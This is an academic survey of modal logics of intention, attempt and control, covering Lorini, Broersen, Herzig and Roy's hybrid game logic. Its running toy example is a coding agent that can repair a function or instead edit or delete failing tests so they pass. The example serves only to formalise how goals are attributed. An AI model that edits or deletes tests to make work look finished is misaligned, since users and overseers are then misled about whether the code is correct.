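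Lorini, Herzig and Castelfranchi (2006), in *Introducing Attempt in a modal logic of intentional action*, present an earlier version. They keep Cohen and Levesque's linear time and the rule that an agent prefers whatever it believes, but make attempts more basic than actions. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩p means that the agent attempts a and p is true afterwards. Every action also has an execution precondition, Pre(a), and doing something is attempting it when the precondition is true:

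⟨a⟩p = ⟨⟨a⟩⟩p ∧ Pre(a)

A further axiom, Goal ⟨⟨a⟩⟩⊤ ↔ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩⊤, states that an agent attempts an action exactly when it has the goal of attempting it. An intention to act now is the goal of actually doing the action, Goal ⟨a⟩⊤. If Pre(*repair*) means that the file is unlocked, the intention leads to a repair as follows:

1. The agent intends to repair now, so Goal ⟨*repair*⟩⊤ is true.
2. By the definition of action, its goal is to attempt the repair while the file is unlocked.
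3. It therefore has the goal of attempting the repair, Goal ⟨⟨*repair*⟩⟩⊤.
4. By the axiom, it attempts the repair.
5. If the file is in fact unlocked, the attempt is a repair. If not, the attempt fails.

The agent cannot have this intention while believing that the file is locked. It would then prefer the file to be both locked, because it prefers whatever it believes, and unlocked, by the second step. But it can *attempt* a repair while believing that the file is locked. Lorini and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which Brett offers Belton fifty dollars to attempt a chess problem within five minutes, whether or not he solves it. Belton may have the goal of attempting to solve the problem without the goal of solving it.

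Bratman's ambidextrous player fits too. He can have the goal of attempting to hit each of two targets, but he cannot intend to hit both, because he believes that hitting both is impossible and so prefers that it not happen.

Failed attempts may still have effects. In another of Lorini and colleagues' examples, an agent points a gun at someone and tries to pull the trigger. This frightens the person even if the agent's hand is not free, but it can wound them only if the hand is free and the gun is loaded. Similarly, a blocked attempt to repair a program could set off a security alert without changing the program.

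The axiom linking goals to attempts is strong in both directions. From left to right, an agent that wants to attempt something now always does, much as in Rao and Georgeff's axiom about acting on intentions. From right to left, an agent attempts only what it wants to attempt. Lorini and colleagues also apply the axiom to sequences of actions during which the agent perceives nothing new. A football robot that has the goal of turning right, advancing and shooting will attempt all three, even if another player blocks it. A coding agent that reads the test results after each step can stop partway, because it perceives something new between actions.

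### Trying as choosing the best chance

The logic of intention and attempt concerns attempts to perform actions, but a user who knows that the agent attempted a repair may still want to know which *outcome* it was trying to bring about. *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic* (Broersen 2011) defines attempts to bring about outcomes. An agent is certain of its own choice but may be wrong about what others, including nature, are choosing at the same time. For instance, someone tries to open a door without expecting anybody to be holding it shut on the other side. The agent assigns a probability to each choice the others might make. Its chance of success for p is the total probability, given its own choice, of the outcomes in which p is true.

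An attempt can't simply be a choice with some chance of success. A choice that gives p a 70 per cent chance gives ¬p a 30 per cent chance, so it would be an attempt at both. Nor does an attempt need a high chance, since people buy lottery tickets in an attempt to win. Broersen concludes that attempts are comparative. An agent attempts p if two conditions hold:

1. No other choice open to it has a higher chance of bringing about p, as far as it believes.
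2. At least one other choice has a lower chance.

The second condition serves the same purpose as the extra clause in the deliberative stit. It ensures that no agent attempts what is certain anyway, or attempts p and ¬p at once.

Now suppose the agent knows that the repair works only 70 per cent of the time and otherwise changes nothing, while editing always makes the tests pass.

| Outcome | *repair* | *edit* | *wait* | Which choices are attempts at it |
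|---|---|---|---|---|
| *pass* | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | *edit* |
| *correct* | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | *repair* |
| *slow* | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | *repair* |
| ¬*correct* | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | *edit*, *wait* |
| ¬*pass* | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | *wait* |

By this definition, the agent that repairs the program is not trying to make the tests pass, because editing the tests would have given it a better chance. It is trying to make the program correct, even though the program can be correct only if the tests pass. Attempts are therefore not closed under entailment, although the plain goal operator is.

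The result for *pass* is hard to accept. A programmer who repairs a function hoping the tests will pass is surely trying to make them pass, even if cheating would be more reliable. The definition is also oddly sensitive to small differences in probability. In the original test-suite model, both actions are certain to make the tests pass, so both count as attempts at *pass*. If the repair had only a 99 per cent chance of working, it would no longer count. Similarly, under this definition, someone who buys one lottery ticket when they could have bought two is not attempting to win.

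This problem arises because the comparison includes every available choice, even those the agent would never consider. If we leave out editing, the repair has the best chance of making the tests pass, so it counts as an attempt again. Van Linder and colleagues suggest that an agent's abilities include its moral capacities, which would justify leaving out editing for an agent that refuses to cheat. Anyone who describes an AI system as "trying to do what a person wants" must also choose which options to compare.

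The definition is more defensible if read narrowly, as picking out what an agent would do if it cared *only* about p. An agent that wanted nothing except passing tests would have edited, so its choice to repair suggests that it wanted something else. But the definition has no operator for goals and does not distinguish *correct* from *slow*, so an agent that regrets the slowness still counts as attempting it. Broersen proves that whenever an agent ensures a result it could have left unensured, it attempts that result. An agent therefore attempts every avoidable side effect of a reliable action.

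### Control and attempt

Stit logics are difficult to compute with. A standard model is typically an infinite tree, so a program can't take one directly as input. Deciding whether a formula is true in some model can take doubly exponential time once the language covers time, and becomes impossible in general once it covers arbitrary groups of agents. Rong and Ding's logic includes time and duties but remains decidable, with stit operators only for single agents and for the group of all agents.

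Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'*, replace the tree with a list of facts, abilities and attempts from which the tree can be generated. The atom C_i p means that agent i controls p, and T_i p means that i attempts to change whether p is true. These atoms can be nested, so if a is the coding agent and u is the user, C_u T_a p means that the user controls whether the coding agent attempts to change p.

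Each list determines the next one. If an agent controls an atom and attempts to change it, the atom changes, and every agent drops its attempt to change it. Everything else stays the same. An unsuccessful attempt therefore persists until someone changes the atom or ends the attempt. Herzig and colleagues compare attempts to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals.

The test-suite model needs some adjustment, because an agent that controls several atoms can change any combination of them. With separate control over *correct* and *slow*, the agent could make the program correct and fast. We can prevent this by using just two atoms, *repaired* and *edited*. *Correct* and *slow* then both abbreviate *repaired*, and *pass* abbreviates *repaired* ∨ *edited*. (The agent also gains a fourth option, which is to do both.) Suppose the user asks for a repair:

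| Step | Who attempts what | Is the function repaired? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user attempts to make the agent attempt a repair: T_u T_a *repaired* | No |
| 1 | The agent attempts a repair: T_a *repaired* | No |
| 2 | Nobody attempts anything | Yes |

This takes two steps because the user controls the agent's attempt and the agent controls the repair. If the agent did not control *repaired*, it would stay at the second line and keep trying unless the user called it off.

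An agent's control can change. Herzig and colleagues model Ulysses, who knows that the sirens can make him try to reach their island. He has himself tied to the mast, which removes his control over whether he gets there. The sirens still make him try, but he fails. Similarly, before reading a potentially manipulative message, a coding agent could protect itself by giving up its permission to edit the tests.

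The logic also represents influence through another agent's preferences. One agent influences another to bring about p if the first agent's present choice guarantees that any rational choice the other makes next will see to it that p. In Herzig and colleagues' example, switching on the heating influences someone who wants the window closed whenever the heating is on to close it. Because the second agent chooses one step later, this avoids the odd result about making others act.

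Checking whether a formula is true in a model of this kind is PSPACE-complete. A program can do it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and no problem solvable within such limits is essentially harder. The result covers formulas about facts, time and agency, with control and attempts described in the model. It depends on the facts that a finite list stops changing after finitely many steps and that only finitely many alternative attempts matter to a stit formula. Checking may still take exponential time in the worst case.

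The drawback is a very simple picture of change, in which a fact changes only if some agent attempts to change it. If *slow* were a separate atom and the program became slow, some agent would have to have been trying to change whether it was slow. Treating *slow* as an abbreviation avoids this, but then *correct* must be an abbreviation too, and T_a *repaired* doesn't show which of the two the agent was aiming for.

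### Is trying a separate event?

Philosophers disagree about what an attempt is. Lorini and colleagues cite Carl Ginet, for whom attempting to do something is a mental act of exerting oneself to do it. They also cite Roderick Chisholm, who holds that an agent trying to move an arm causes some event, probably in the brain, and that other causes then move the arm. On such views, the attempt is a separate event and can occur even when the arm is paralysed. Wilfrid Sellars held that trying to do something is, roughly, doing one thing that one thinks is likely to turn into it. The attempt is then an ordinary action, described by what the agent hopes will come of it. Broersen's account is closer to Sellars's, because it treats an attempt as a choice that compares well with the alternatives, with no extra mental act behind it.

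Cases of hopeless trying count against the second view. In *Trying without fail*, Holguín and Lederman (2023) describe someone who pushes a brick wall as hard as they can to prove that they can't push it over. They argue that this person is trying, since pretending to try would prove nothing about the wall. On Sellars's account the person isn't trying, because they don't think success is likely. Broersen's definition has the same result, since the chance of success is zero and no alternative can have a lower one. The logic of intention and attempt allows the case, just as it allowed an agent to attempt to repair a file it believed was locked.

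Holguín and Lederman also argue that a person tries to do something if and only if they try to try to do it. An agent that tries to try would then always succeed in trying. The axiom that an agent attempts whatever it has the goal of attempting expresses a similar idea. In the logic of control and attempt, by contrast, an agent can attempt to start attempting a repair before it is attempting one, and if it has no control over its own attempts, it may never start attempting the repair.

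For a coding agent, part of this dispute has a practical answer. When the agent issues a command to rewrite a function, a log can record the command separately from its result, so an observer can identify an attempted *action* even when it fails. An attempted *outcome* is harder to identify, because the agent may issue the same command whether it is trying to make the program correct or to make the tests pass.

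## Hybrid logic: naming the outcomes an agent intends

The logics described so far have names for actions and strategies, and hybrid logic adds names for outcomes. *A dynamic-epistemic hybrid logic for intentions and information changes in strategic games* (Roy 2009) uses these names in a logic for several agents who choose at the same time and may have intentions about one another.

### Four additions to modal logic

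A nominal is a propositional symbol that is true at exactly one state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hybrid Logic* gives the example "It is five o'clock 15 November 2021", which is true at exactly one time and can therefore name that time. An ordinary atom can stand for a sentence like "It is raining", which is true at many times.

Let n0, n1, n2 and n3 be nominals for the four states of the test-suite model. The table gives the truth clause for nominals and for three operators that logicians often add to them.

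| Formula | True at a state s if and only if | Example, evaluated at s0 |
|---|---|---|
| i (nominal) | s is the state that i names | ⟨*wait*⟩n3 is true and ⟨*wait*⟩n0 is false |
| @i p (satisfaction operator) | p is true at the state that i names | @n1 *correct* is true |
| E p (global modality) | p is true at some state in the model | E(*correct* ∧ ¬*slow*) is false |
| ↓x.p (binder) | p is true at s when x names s | ↓x.[*wait*]¬x is true |

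The first example records that waiting takes the agent to a new state, even though s0 and s3 agree on every atom. Since nominals are formulas, they can also appear after the goal operator. At s0, I n1 is true only if the goal set is {s1}. The formula I(n1 ∨ n2) ∧ ¬I¬n1 ∧ ¬I¬n2 is true only if the goal set is {s1, s2}, because the first conjunct excludes every other state and the other two ensure that s1 and s2 are included. A formula with nominals can therefore list a goal set member by member.

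With the satisfaction operator, it doesn't matter where the evaluation starts. For example, @n1 *correct* is true even at s2, where the program is incorrect. The operator can also express identity between states. The formula @n0 n3 means that s0 and s3 are the same state, which is false.

The global modality has a counterpart, A p, which means that p is true at every state and abbreviates ¬E¬p. Khaitovich and Özgün gave their operator ⊞ the same truth clause. A language with E doesn't need a separate satisfaction operator, since @i p is equivalent to E(i ∧ p). Nominals and atoms behave differently under E. E(*pass* ∧ *correct*) and E(*pass* ∧ ¬*correct*) are both true in the test-suite model, because different states satisfy them. If we replace *pass* with a nominal, the two formulas can't both be true, because a nominal is true at only one state, and that state can't be both correct and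 incorrect.

The binder ↓x makes x a name for whatever state the evaluation has reached. For an agent with goal set {s1, s2}, the formula ↓x.I ¬x is true at s0, because x then names s0 and is false at both s1 and s2. This means the agent intends to be in a state other than its current one. An agent with goal set {s3} also satisfies the formula, although it intends only to wait.

Areces and ten Cate, in *Hybrid Logics*, describe the binder as storing a state and the satisfaction operator as retrieving it. They use the two together to define "until", which Cohen and Levesque needed for persistent goals. If ◇ means "at some later state" and □ means "at every later state", then a version of p U q is

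↓x.◇↓y.(q ∧ @x □(◇y → p))

To evaluate the formula, call the present state x and find a later state where q is true. Call that state y, go back to x, and check that p is true at every later state that comes before y.

### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Arthur Prior developed hybrid logic in the 1960s to defend his view that tense is more basic than instants of time. Many people would instead explain "it will rain" as meaning that there is a later instant at which it rains. Prior wanted to express everything one can say about instants, and about which is earlier, in a logic of tenses. He did so by treating each instant as a proposition true only at that instant, and by adding satisfaction operators and a quantifier over instants. Some philosophers suspect that the quantifier brings instants back in as basic objects.

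The name "hybrid" fits because a nominal is both a term, which refers to something, and a formula, which is true or false. Roy uses nominals and the global modality but not the binder, which was introduced only in the 1990s.

### Games with intentions

When Roy wrote, game theorists had detailed models of what players know about one another, but these left out intentions. Logicians had studied intention mostly for one agent at a time. Roy combines the two approaches, starting from games in strategic form. Such a game has a finite set of agents, a finite set of strategies for each agent, and preferences for each agent over the outcomes. An outcome is a strategy profile, which assigns one strategy to every agent.

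In his example, Ann and Bob each choose between Restaurant A and Restaurant B without knowing the other's choice. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same restaurant and 0 otherwise.

A state in this logic has more to it than a strategy profile. It represents the moment when everyone has chosen but nobody has yet learned the others' choices, and it also settles what each agent knows and intends. Two states can therefore share a profile and differ in the intentions behind it. Each agent has two relations between states:

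- The *information relation* links a state to the states that the agent can't tell apart from it. Agents always know their own choices.
- The *intention relation* links a state to the members of the agent's goal set there.

The intention relation must satisfy two constraints. An agent's goal set is never empty, so its intentions are consistent. The goal set is also the same at any two states the agent can't tell apart, so agents know what they intend. Neither constraint stops an agent from intending something it knows will not happen.

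In this framework, the coding agent is the only player in a game with three strategies. Its possible states are s1, s2 and s3. They no longer include the starting point s0, because the agent hasn't chosen yet at s0.

### The restaurant game, state by state

Roy gives Ann and Bob the following choices and intentions. The nominals AA, AB, BA and BB name the four states, with Ann's choice first.

| State | Name | Ann's goal set | Bob's goal set |
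|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | AA | {w1} | {w1} |
| w2 | AB | {w1} | {w1, w2, w3, w4} |
| w3 | BA | {w1, w3} | {w1} |
| w4 | BB | {w1, w3} | {w1, w2, w3, w4} |

Ann knows where she is going but not where Bob is going, so she can't tell w1 from w2, or w3 from w4. Similarly, Bob can't tell w1 from w3, or w2 from w4.

At w1, Ann and Bob both intend to meet at Restaurant A, and both go there. Neither knows that the plan will work. As far as Ann knows, she could be at w2, where Bob goes to the other restaurant and has no particular intention.

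At w2, Ann has the same intention as at w1, but she eats alone. Every state is compatible with Bob's intentions, so he intends only what is true throughout the model.

At w3, Bob goes to A to meet Ann, and Ann goes to B. Her goal set contains w1 and w3, so she intends neither to meet him nor to avoid him. Bob's goal set is {w1} at exactly these two states, so I_Bob AA, which means that Bob intends to meet Ann at A, is true throughout Ann's goal set. This makes I_Ann I_Bob AA true, which means that Ann intends that Bob intend to meet her at A.

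At w4, Ann has the same intentions as at w3, because she can't tell the two states apart. Bob goes to B with no particular intention. They meet, although neither intended it.

Roy offers the reading of w3 as one way to see the case, and takes no position on whether people really have intentions about other people's intentions. The model equally supports a simpler reading, in which Ann just intends that Bob go to A. Bob goes to A only at w1 and w3, so "Bob goes to A" and "Bob intends to meet Ann at A" are true at the same states. The operator therefore can't distinguish them, just as it can't distinguish *correct* from *slow*.

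### The language and its nominals

The language has atoms, nominals, the usual connectives, the global modality, and two operators for each agent i. K_i p means that i knows p, and I_i p means that i intends p. The intention operator has the same truth clause as the plain goal operator, applied to i's goal set, so it is a normal modal operator.

The logic has axioms for normal operators and for knowledge, plus one for each feature of the intention relation. The axiom I_i p → ¬I_i ¬p corresponds to the goal set being non-empty, and I_i p → K_i I_i p corresponds to the agent knowing its own intentions. Roy proves that the axioms are complete.

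The language also needs a way to express what an agent chooses. Roy prefers to use nominals rather than add a special atom for each strategy, such as "Ann goes to A", which he considers ad hoc. His reasons are that logicians already understand hybrid logic well and that it can express standard ideas from game theory such as Nash equilibrium. With nominals, "Ann goes to A" becomes AA ∨ AB, a list of the states where she does. "If Ann goes to A, she knows it" is then (AA ∨ AB) → K_Ann(AA ∨ AB).

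The list is accurate only if every state where Ann goes to A has a name, and it has to be rewritten for each model, whereas a special atom would stay the same. The case for nominals is therefore stronger if they can express something that special atoms can't.

### Intention-rationality

An agent i is *intention-rational* at a state if its goal set contains at least one state where it makes the same choice, so that the choice does not exclude everything it intends. Roy writes this as a disjunction of formulas ¬I_i ¬σ, with one nominal σ for each state where i makes that choice.

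A coding agent acting alone meets this condition if its action leads into its goal set. The condition is weaker when there are other agents. In the restaurant game, Ann and Bob are intention-rational at all four states, including the two where they fail to meet. At w2, Ann's trip to A doesn't bring about w1, the state she intends, but she makes the same choice at w1. Bob's choice could hardly fail the condition, since his goal set excludes no states.

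Agents always know whether they are intention-rational, because the condition depends only on their choices and intentions, and they know both. Roy (2008), in *Thinking before Acting*, finds this surprising, since the definition doesn't mention knowledge. Anyone who thinks people can fail to notice a mismatch between their choices and intentions has to deny that people always know both.

Special atoms would work as well as nominals in this definition. If *a* stands for "Ann goes to A", then ¬I_Ann ¬*a* is true exactly when her goal set contains a state where she goes to A.

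### Announcements

Agents may learn something after forming their intentions. The formula [p!]q means that if p is true, then q is true after a public announcement of p. The announcement is truthful and nobody doubts it, so it changes what agents know by deleting every state where p was false.

Its effect on intentions is harder to settle, because the truth can conflict with what an agent intends. Roy uses a simple rule with two cases:

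1. If some states in the agent's goal set survive the deletion, they become its new goal set.
2. If none survive, its new goal set contains every remaining state.

In the second case, the agent gives up its old intentions and adopts no specific new ones. The rule ensures that no goal set becomes empty.

Suppose Ann and Bob are at w2, and somebody announces that Bob is going to B. This deletes w1 and w3, so Ann now knows that she is at w2. The only state she intended has been deleted, so her new goal set is {w2, w4}, and she no longer intends anything in particular. Before the announcement, she also intended to go to A, because she does so at w1. She loses this intention too, although it is still achievable and she is carrying it out. A person who learned that a friend wasn't coming might well still intend to eat. Roy presents the rule as a starting point that needs no new machinery, and suggests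 that theories of belief revision could supply better rules.

Deletion can also leave a nominal without a state to name. After the announcement, AA and BA name nothing, and the logic treats them as false everywhere.

Any formula with announcements is equivalent to one without them. For example, "after the announcement of p, i intends q" translates into a condition on the original model. If p is true and compatible with i's intentions, q must be true after the announcement at every state in i's goal set where p is true. If p is true but incompatible with i's intentions, q must be true after the announcement at every remaining state. Because such translations always exist, the completeness proof for the logic without announcements extends to the logic with them.

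### Removing strategies from a game

In Bratman and colleagues' architecture, an agent's plans filter out incompatible options. Roy and Martin van Hees turned this idea into an operation on games called *cleaning*, in which each agent discards the strategies that could never lead to an outcome it intends.

Suppose that Ann's goal set is {w1} and Bob's is {w1, w4}, at every state. Ann intends to meet Bob at A, while Bob is happy to meet at either restaurant. Cleaning proceeds as follows:

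1. Ann discards Restaurant B, because she goes there at no state in her goal set. This removes w3 and w4.
2. Bob can no longer achieve w4, so his goal set shrinks to {w1}.
3. Bob now discards Restaurant B too. This removes w2.

Only w1 is left. Ann's firmer intention has settled where they will meet, although the payoffs gave neither restaurant an advantage.

The first round of cleaning removes exactly the states where some agent is not intention-rational, so it has the same effect as publicly announcing that every agent is intention-rational. The second round has the same effect as repeating the announcement. This equivalence requires each agent to have the same goal set at every state, because cleaning applies one goal set per agent to the whole game, while the announcement removes a state based on the goal sets agents have at that state. Goal sets that don't vary are also common knowledge,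 meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Roy concludes that cleaning tacitly assumes common knowledge of intentions, which agents rarely have.

His formal definition keeps a state if *some* agent is intention-rational there, and his theorem concerns the announcement that some agent is intention-rational. In this example, that announcement would delete no states, since Bob is intention-rational at all four. The example needs the stronger announcement that every agent is intention-rational.

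The dissertation explains why there are two versions of cleaning. Suppose Ann still intends to meet Bob at Restaurant A, but Bob intends to eat at A while Ann eats at B, so his goal set is {w3}. In what Roy calls individualistic cleaning, each considers only their own intentions, and both discard Restaurant B. This leaves only w1, where Bob doesn't get what he intended. In the next round he has to discard his remaining strategy, and the game is empty.

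The announcement avoids this result. It also leaves only w1, but the rule for revising intentions then gives Bob the goal set {w1}, so he has nothing more to discard. Individualistic cleaning and the announcement about every agent therefore delete the same states in the first round, but they result in the same intentions only if every agent keeps at least one intended state.

In *altruistic* cleaning, an agent keeps any strategy that could lead to an outcome somebody intends. Ann keeps Restaurant B because Bob's plan requires her to go there, while Bob discards Restaurant B. Both w1 and w3 remain. Roy proves that altruistic cleaning is always complete after one round, and that it never empties a game in which every agent starts with an achievable intention. But it is demanding, because Ann has to keep open an option that is useless to her.

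For models that include information, Roy uses a looser definition of altruistic cleaning, which keeps a state if some agent is intention-rational there. In the example, this also keeps w2, where Bob's choice serves nobody's intentions. With this definition and goal sets that do not vary, cleaning matches the announcement exactly. An agent is intention-rational at every state it intends, so no intended state is deleted and nobody has to revise an intention.

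### Intentions that vary from state to state

When agents are uncertain about one another's intentions, goal sets have to differ between states. Announcing intention-rationality can then make the announced statement false. Roy shows this using the restaurant game with a different set of intentions.

| State | Ann's goal set | Bob's goal set | Who is intention-rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (both go to A) | {w2, w4} | {w3, w4} | both |
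| w2 (Ann to A, Bob to B) | {w3} | {w1} | neither |
| w3 (Ann to B, Bob to A) | {w2} | {w4} | neither |
| w4 (both go to B) | {w4} | {w4} | both |

The announcement deletes w2 and w3, whether it concerns some agent or every agent. At w1, both agents' goal sets shrink to {w4}, where both go to B. But both have gone to A at w1, so neither is intention-rational any longer. Ann's choice was compatible with her intentions only because of w2, which is now gone. Repeating the announcement would delete w1 as well, though nobody at w1 could truthfully repeat it.

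Ann and Bob know their own choices and intentions, and in this model that is enough for each of them to tell all four states apart. Their intentions are therefore common knowledge at each state, so the example does not really involve uncertainty. This common knowledge does not prevent the problem, but the stronger condition that goal sets be the same throughout the model does.

### Intending what one knows will not happen

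Intention-rationality does not depend on what agents know about each other. In another of Roy's models, Ann goes to A intending to meet Bob there, although she knows that he has gone to B. Bob has gone to B intending to meet her there, although he knows that she is at A. Both are intention-rational, because each has made the choice that the intended meeting requires.

To exclude such cases, Roy defines a stronger condition, *epistemic* intention-rationality, which requires the agent's goal set to contain a state that the agent considers possible. This is equivalent to the principle that an agent never intends what it knows to be false (I_i p → ¬K_i ¬p). The condition resembles Sadek's weak realism, which requires the preferred states to overlap with the belief set, but it uses knowledge instead of belief.

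The formula must require a single state to be both compatible with the agent's intentions and possible as far as the agent knows. Nominals can express this, but special atoms for strategies cannot. Ann's goal set and the set of states she considers possible each contain a state where she goes to A, but these are different states. An atom for "Ann goes to A" is true at both, so it cannot distinguish them. Because a nominal is true at only one state, a disjunction of formulas ¬I_i ¬σ ∧ ¬K_i ¬σ expresses the condition exactly.

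The two conditions lead to two ways of removing options. The results that Roy proves about them concern the weaker announcements, that *some* agent satisfies the condition:

- Announcing epistemic intention-rationality never makes itself false, even if goal sets vary, and a second announcement changes nothing.
- Announcing plain intention-rationality may have to be repeated, but it also reaches a point where further repetition changes nothing. Some agent is then intention-rational at every remaining state.
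- Every state that survives the first operation also survives the second, but the reverse can fail.

The repetition ends because the model has finitely many states and deleted states never return. Eventually an announcement deletes nothing, which leaves all the goal sets intact, so the next announcement can't change anything either.

The model in which Ann and Bob wait at different restaurants illustrates the last result. Both agents are intention-rational at all four states, so the plain announcement never deletes a state, even when repeated. The epistemic announcement deletes the state where each waits for someone they know isn't coming. That state was the only one in Ann's goal set at w1, so she must revise her intentions there.

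### Preferences and the source of intentions

These results do not depend on the payoffs of the restaurant game. Roy keeps preferences in the background to concentrate on how intentions change a game. The logic therefore allows Ann and Bob both to intend that they miss each other, which is the worst outcome for both. In this game, Ann and Bob could not choose between the two restaurants on the basis of preferences anyway, and on Bratman's account intentions serve partly to settle such ties. In a game where one meeting place is better, an agent's intention to meet at the worse one seems to need an explanation, but the logic cannot require one.

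Roy's dissertation connects preference and intention with preference operators and a further principle. If an agent prefers every outcome where p is true to every outcome where q is true, and it intends p ∨ q, then it must intend p. This works well if one outcome is best for everybody. It fails in the Battle of the Sexes, a game where a husband prefers boxing and his wife prefers ballet, but both would rather be together than apart. Each intends their own favourite of the two joint outings, so he goes to the boxing match and she goes to the ballet. The principle depends only on an agent's own preferences, so it gives the agent no reason to consider what the other intends.

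The model takes the goal sets as given. The logic derives what follows from Ann's intentions and how they change when she learns something, but it does not explain how she came to have them or how Bob could discover them. Intention-rationality helps him little, since seeing Ann go to Restaurant A would rule out only three of the fifteen non-empty goal sets she could have.

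## Named states and dynamic operators compared

Names pick out particular outcomes, while dynamic operators describe what happens when an agent acts, or when its information or desires change. KARO has dynamic operators but no names, while Roy's logic has names and an operator for announcements. Adding either tool lets a logic express more goal attributions but can make it harder to compute with.

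### Two outcomes with the same description

Suppose the coding agent has a fourth action, *delete*, which removes the failing tests instead of changing them. It leads from s0 to a new state, s4, where *pass* is true and *correct* and *slow* are false, just as at s2. Consider two agents that differ only in their goals. The editor has the goal set {s2} at every state, so it intends to change the tests. The tamperer has the goal set {s2, s4} at every state, so it is indifferent between changing the tests and deleting them.

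Can a formula without names separate the two agents? Logicians settle such questions with a bisimulation, which pairs states of one model with states of another. Call paired states counterparts. A state may have several, and the pairing must meet three conditions:

1. Counterparts have the same atoms.
2. If s and t are counterparts and an arrow leads from s to s′, then an arrow of the same kind leads from t to a counterpart of s′.
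3. The same is true in the other direction, from t to s.

Each action has its own kind of arrow, and goal arrows lead from a state to every member of its goal set.

The relation between the editor's model and the tamperer's pairs each state with itself, and also pairs s2 with s4 and s4 with s2. Paired states satisfy the same atoms. The actions at s0 have the same results in both models, and no other state has any actions. The tamperer has a goal arrow to s4 that the editor lacks, but the editor's arrow to s2 meets the third condition because s2 is paired with s4.

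It follows that counterparts satisfy the same formulas, provided the formulas contain only atoms, the usual connectives, I and the action operators. The proof starts with the shortest formulas and works upwards:

- Counterparts agree on atoms by the first condition.
- If they agree on p and q, they agree on ¬p and p ∧ q.
- Suppose I p is false at s. Then p is false at some s′ in G(s). By the second condition, G(t) contains a counterpart t′ of s′. Since p is shorter than I p, we already know that s′ and t′ agree on it, so p is false at t′ and I p is false at t. The third condition gives the reverse, and the same argument works for [a]p.

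The state s0 is its own counterpart, so every such formula has the same truth value at s0 for both agents. Adding the global modality E doesn't change this, because every state in each model has a counterpart in the other.

With a nominal n2 for s2, the formula I n2 is true of the editor and false of the tamperer. The proof no longer works because n2 is true at s2 and false at s4, so the two states cannot be counterparts. Areces and ten Cate define a hybrid bisimulation by also requiring that counterparts satisfy the same nominals and that states with the same name are counterparts. They report that a first-order condition on a single state is expressible with nominals and satisfaction operators if and only if it always has the same truth value at counterparts.

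Names therefore let a modeller distinguish "this very outcome" from "any outcome like it". Adding an atom *deleted* or an operator for past actions could also do this. If ⟨*edit*⁻⟩⊤ means that the agent has just edited the tests, then I⟨*edit*⁻⟩⊤ is true only of the editor. But if a single action could lead by chance to either s2 or s4, the past-action operator could not distinguish the two states, while a name still could.

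A name also does not specify what the agent values about the outcome. Someone who knows only that I n2 is true cannot predict what the agent will do in another project, where s2 does not exist. Names cannot distinguish *correct* from *slow*, because both are true at the same state.

### Laws about unnamed relations

A nominal can also appear in a general law, which must hold whichever state the nominal names. The law n → I ¬n holds exactly when no state belongs to its own goal set, so an agent never intends to stay in its current state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no formula of ordinary modal logic expresses this property, irreflexivity. Another law bans ties between states, as Khan and Lespérance banned ties in their ranking of goals. If □ means "at every state at least as desirable as this one" and ◇ means "at some such state", this law is n → □(◇n → n).

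Areces and ten Cate prove that if a designer adds any laws containing nominals but no ordinary atoms to the standard axioms of hybrid logic, the resulting logic is automatically complete for the models that obey those laws. Without names, each new condition may need its own completeness proof. Such laws cannot express some conditions, however, including the requirement that any two paths from a state can always rejoin.

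Naming every state also makes it possible to describe a model completely as a list of formulas. For the test-suite model, the list includes @n0⟨*repair*⟩n1, @n1 *correct* and @n2 ¬*correct*.

### When a dynamic operator can be translated away

Action operators such as [*repair*] follow arrows within a model. They connect goals with means, and with repetition they can describe what an agent could reach in any finite number of steps. Names can't replace repetition because hybrid logic, even with the binder, translates into first-order logic, which cannot express "after some finite number of steps" in a way that works for every model.

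Other dynamic operators, such as public announcement, evaluate a formula in a changed model. Such an operator may be dispensable, as it was in Roy's logic. A reduction axiom is an equivalence that moves it further inside a formula, and a suitable set of these axioms moves it inwards until it disappears. For announcements and knowledge, the axioms are:

| Formula with an announcement | Equivalent formula |
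|---|---|
| [p!]q, where q is an atom | p → q |
| [p!]¬r | p → ¬[p!]r |
| [p!](r ∧ s) | [p!]r ∧ [p!]s |
| [p!]K r | p → K[p!]r |

Suppose a user sees that the tests pass but can't tell whether the agent repaired the function or edited the tests. The user's possible states are s1 and s2. To find out whether an announcement that the program is correct will let the user know that it is slow, we check whether [*correct*!]K *slow* is true at s1. The last axiom turns this formula into *correct* → K[*correct*!]*slow*, and the first turns that into *correct* → K(*correct* → *slow*). The result is true because the user already knows that if the program is correct, it is slow.

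Announcements can make formulas much shorter even when they are dispensable. They can also delete named states, so *A logic toolbox for modeling knowledge and information in multi-agent systems* (Hansen, 2011) allows nominals that name nothing. The paper gives a complete set of axioms for the combined logic. The automatic completeness result for laws without ordinary atoms also holds for this logic.

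### Ranking states by plausibility and desirability

*A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini 2021) uses both named states and dynamic operators in the Dynamic Logic of Cognitive Attitudes. In its models, every state has at least one name, and each agent has three relations. The relation ≡ links states that the agent can't tell apart, and the states it links to the present one form the agent's information set. The agent ranks all states in that set by plausibility and by desirability, with ties allowed. s ≤P t means that t is at least as plausible as s, and s ≤D t means that t is at least as desirable. The two rankings are independent, so the logic does not build in wishful thinking.

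The programs in this logic are ways of moving between states when evaluating an attitude, whereas in PDL they were things the agent does. Besides sequence, choice and tests, the language has:

- the converse −π, which runs π backwards;
- the intersection π ∩ π′, which goes from s to t only if both π and π′ do;
- the complement of ≤P or ≤D, which leads to the states in the information set that the ordering itself does not lead to.

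From these, Lorini defines <P, which leads to strictly more plausible states, and >D, which leads to strictly less desirable ones. Belief is the program ≡ ; ([<P]⊥)?, where ⊥ is always false. The program moves to any state in the information set and ends there only if no state is more plausible than that one. The agent believes p if p is true in every state where the program can end.

For a finite information set, the main definitions are as follows.

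| Attitude | When the agent has it |
|---|---|
| Belief that p | p is true at all the most plausible states |
| Desire that p (Des p) | p is false at all the least desirable states |
| Strong desire that p (SDes p) | every state where p is true is more desirable than every state where p is false |
| Optimistic preference for p over q | the best state where p is true is better than the best where q is true |
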